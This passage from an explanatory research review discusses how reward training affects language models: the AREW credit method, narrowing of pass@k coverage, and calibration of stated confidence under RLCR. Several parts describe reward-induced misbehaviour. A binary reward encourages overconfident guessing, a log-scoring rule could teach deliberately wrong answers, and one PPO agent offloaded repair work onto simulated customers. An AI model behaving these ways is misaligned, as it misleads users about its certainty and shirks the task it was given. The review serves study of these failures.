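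They call this condition "information self-locking" and give a theorem for agents that are weak at both asking questions and using the answers. Each update can improve the agent's questions only in proportion to how well it uses answers, and its use of answers only in proportion to its current skill at both. The theorem sets a minimum time for escape but doesn't prove that the agent stays stuck permanently, so self-locking may be very slow learning rather than a delusion.

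The proposed remedy, AREW, gives credit to individual steps. It marks a question with a plus if it brings out new information and a minus if it doesn't. It can also mark each belief update by whether confidence in the correct answer rose. If an attempt has three pluses and two minuses, AREW adds a third of a fixed amount to the credit of each plus step and subtracts half of that amount from each minus step. These changes cancel out, and the final reward stays the same.

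AREW improved on PPO in all 28 comparisons across seven tasks, two models and two versions of the method, though in one case by only 0.4 points. In one preference task, Qwen's success rose from 18.3% to 80.3%. When the researchers flipped half the marks at random, success was still 30.3%, although under their theory such marks should bring no improvement on average. Some of the gain in that task may therefore come from chance differences between runs or from an effect the theory leaves out.

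They also tested AREW on a customer-service task with a larger model. With ordinary PPO, the agent increasingly told the simulated customer to carry out repairs and used its own tools less. This solved some cases, but not those where the agent had to make a repair itself. Over the same 70 training steps, AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50. The 2025 and 2026 papers share several researchers, including their lead author, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

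### Whether reward narrows what a model tries

In the interviews, reward training made agents rely less on new evidence. Researchers also dispute whether reward training makes models try fewer ways of solving a problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training by giving each one many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

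Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose training raises the chance of solving problem A from 50% to 95% but lowers the chance of solving problem B from 2% to 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to about 48%, but the chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

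Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the trained version by about 9% when each had 128 attempts per problem.

A model given so many attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, each model had solved 25 of these problems. The original model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the original model's wide coverage in that set. They are even less likely in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests.

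The comparisons are good evidence that the training caused the narrowing, but the mechanism is less clear. When the researchers made the trained model's output as random as the original's, the gap shrank slightly but didn't close, so less random output is only part of the cause. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight also helped only slightly. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

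Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They checked how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions, but only for two problems. They also found that training a model on a stronger model's written solutions let it solve more problems than before, so the limit didn't come from the size of the network.

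*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title. A curriculum usually moves from easier tasks to harder ones. The earlier calculation suggests why this could help. If practice on easier tasks raises the chance of success on a hard one from 1% to 10%, the share of groups with at least one success rises from 8% to 57%. Yue and colleagues' results don't rule this out or settle whether larger-scale training could take a model beyond its original limits.

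### Confidence when only the answer counts

Rewarding only correct answers can also affect how sure a model says it is. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong answer earns the same whether the model calls it certain or a guess. Admitting that it doesn't know also earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so the model earns more on average by guessing.

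Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested an alternative called RLCR, which also scores the model's stated confidence. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 if it claims certainty and 0.36 if it states 60% confidence. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of p. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

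Some scoring rules for confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence. Such a reward could teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

The researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that many questions lacked the necessary evidence. They then compared the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. A calibration error of 0 means the two match.

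| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with a right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA but increased it on the other datasets. Both results fit a model whose stated confidence is near 100% for every answer. Such a model's calibration error is its share of wrong answers, which is 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. The error fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, not because the model reported lower confidence. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

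Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge how likely the first model's answers were to be right. This reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07, so the question and answer contained signs of uncertainty that the first model's stated confidence did not reflect. On the other datasets, the error was 0.24, slightly worse than with RLCR. The method also requires running two large models.

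RLCR and right-or-wrong training started from the same model and used the same questions. Besides having a different reward, the RLCR model practised analysing its uncertainty and stating its confidence throughout training, while the other model had to state its confidence only in the tests. The comparison shows that RLCR as a whole improves calibration, but not how much of the improvement comes from the reward alone. The missing control is a model that practises stating its confidence but is rewarded only for correct answers.
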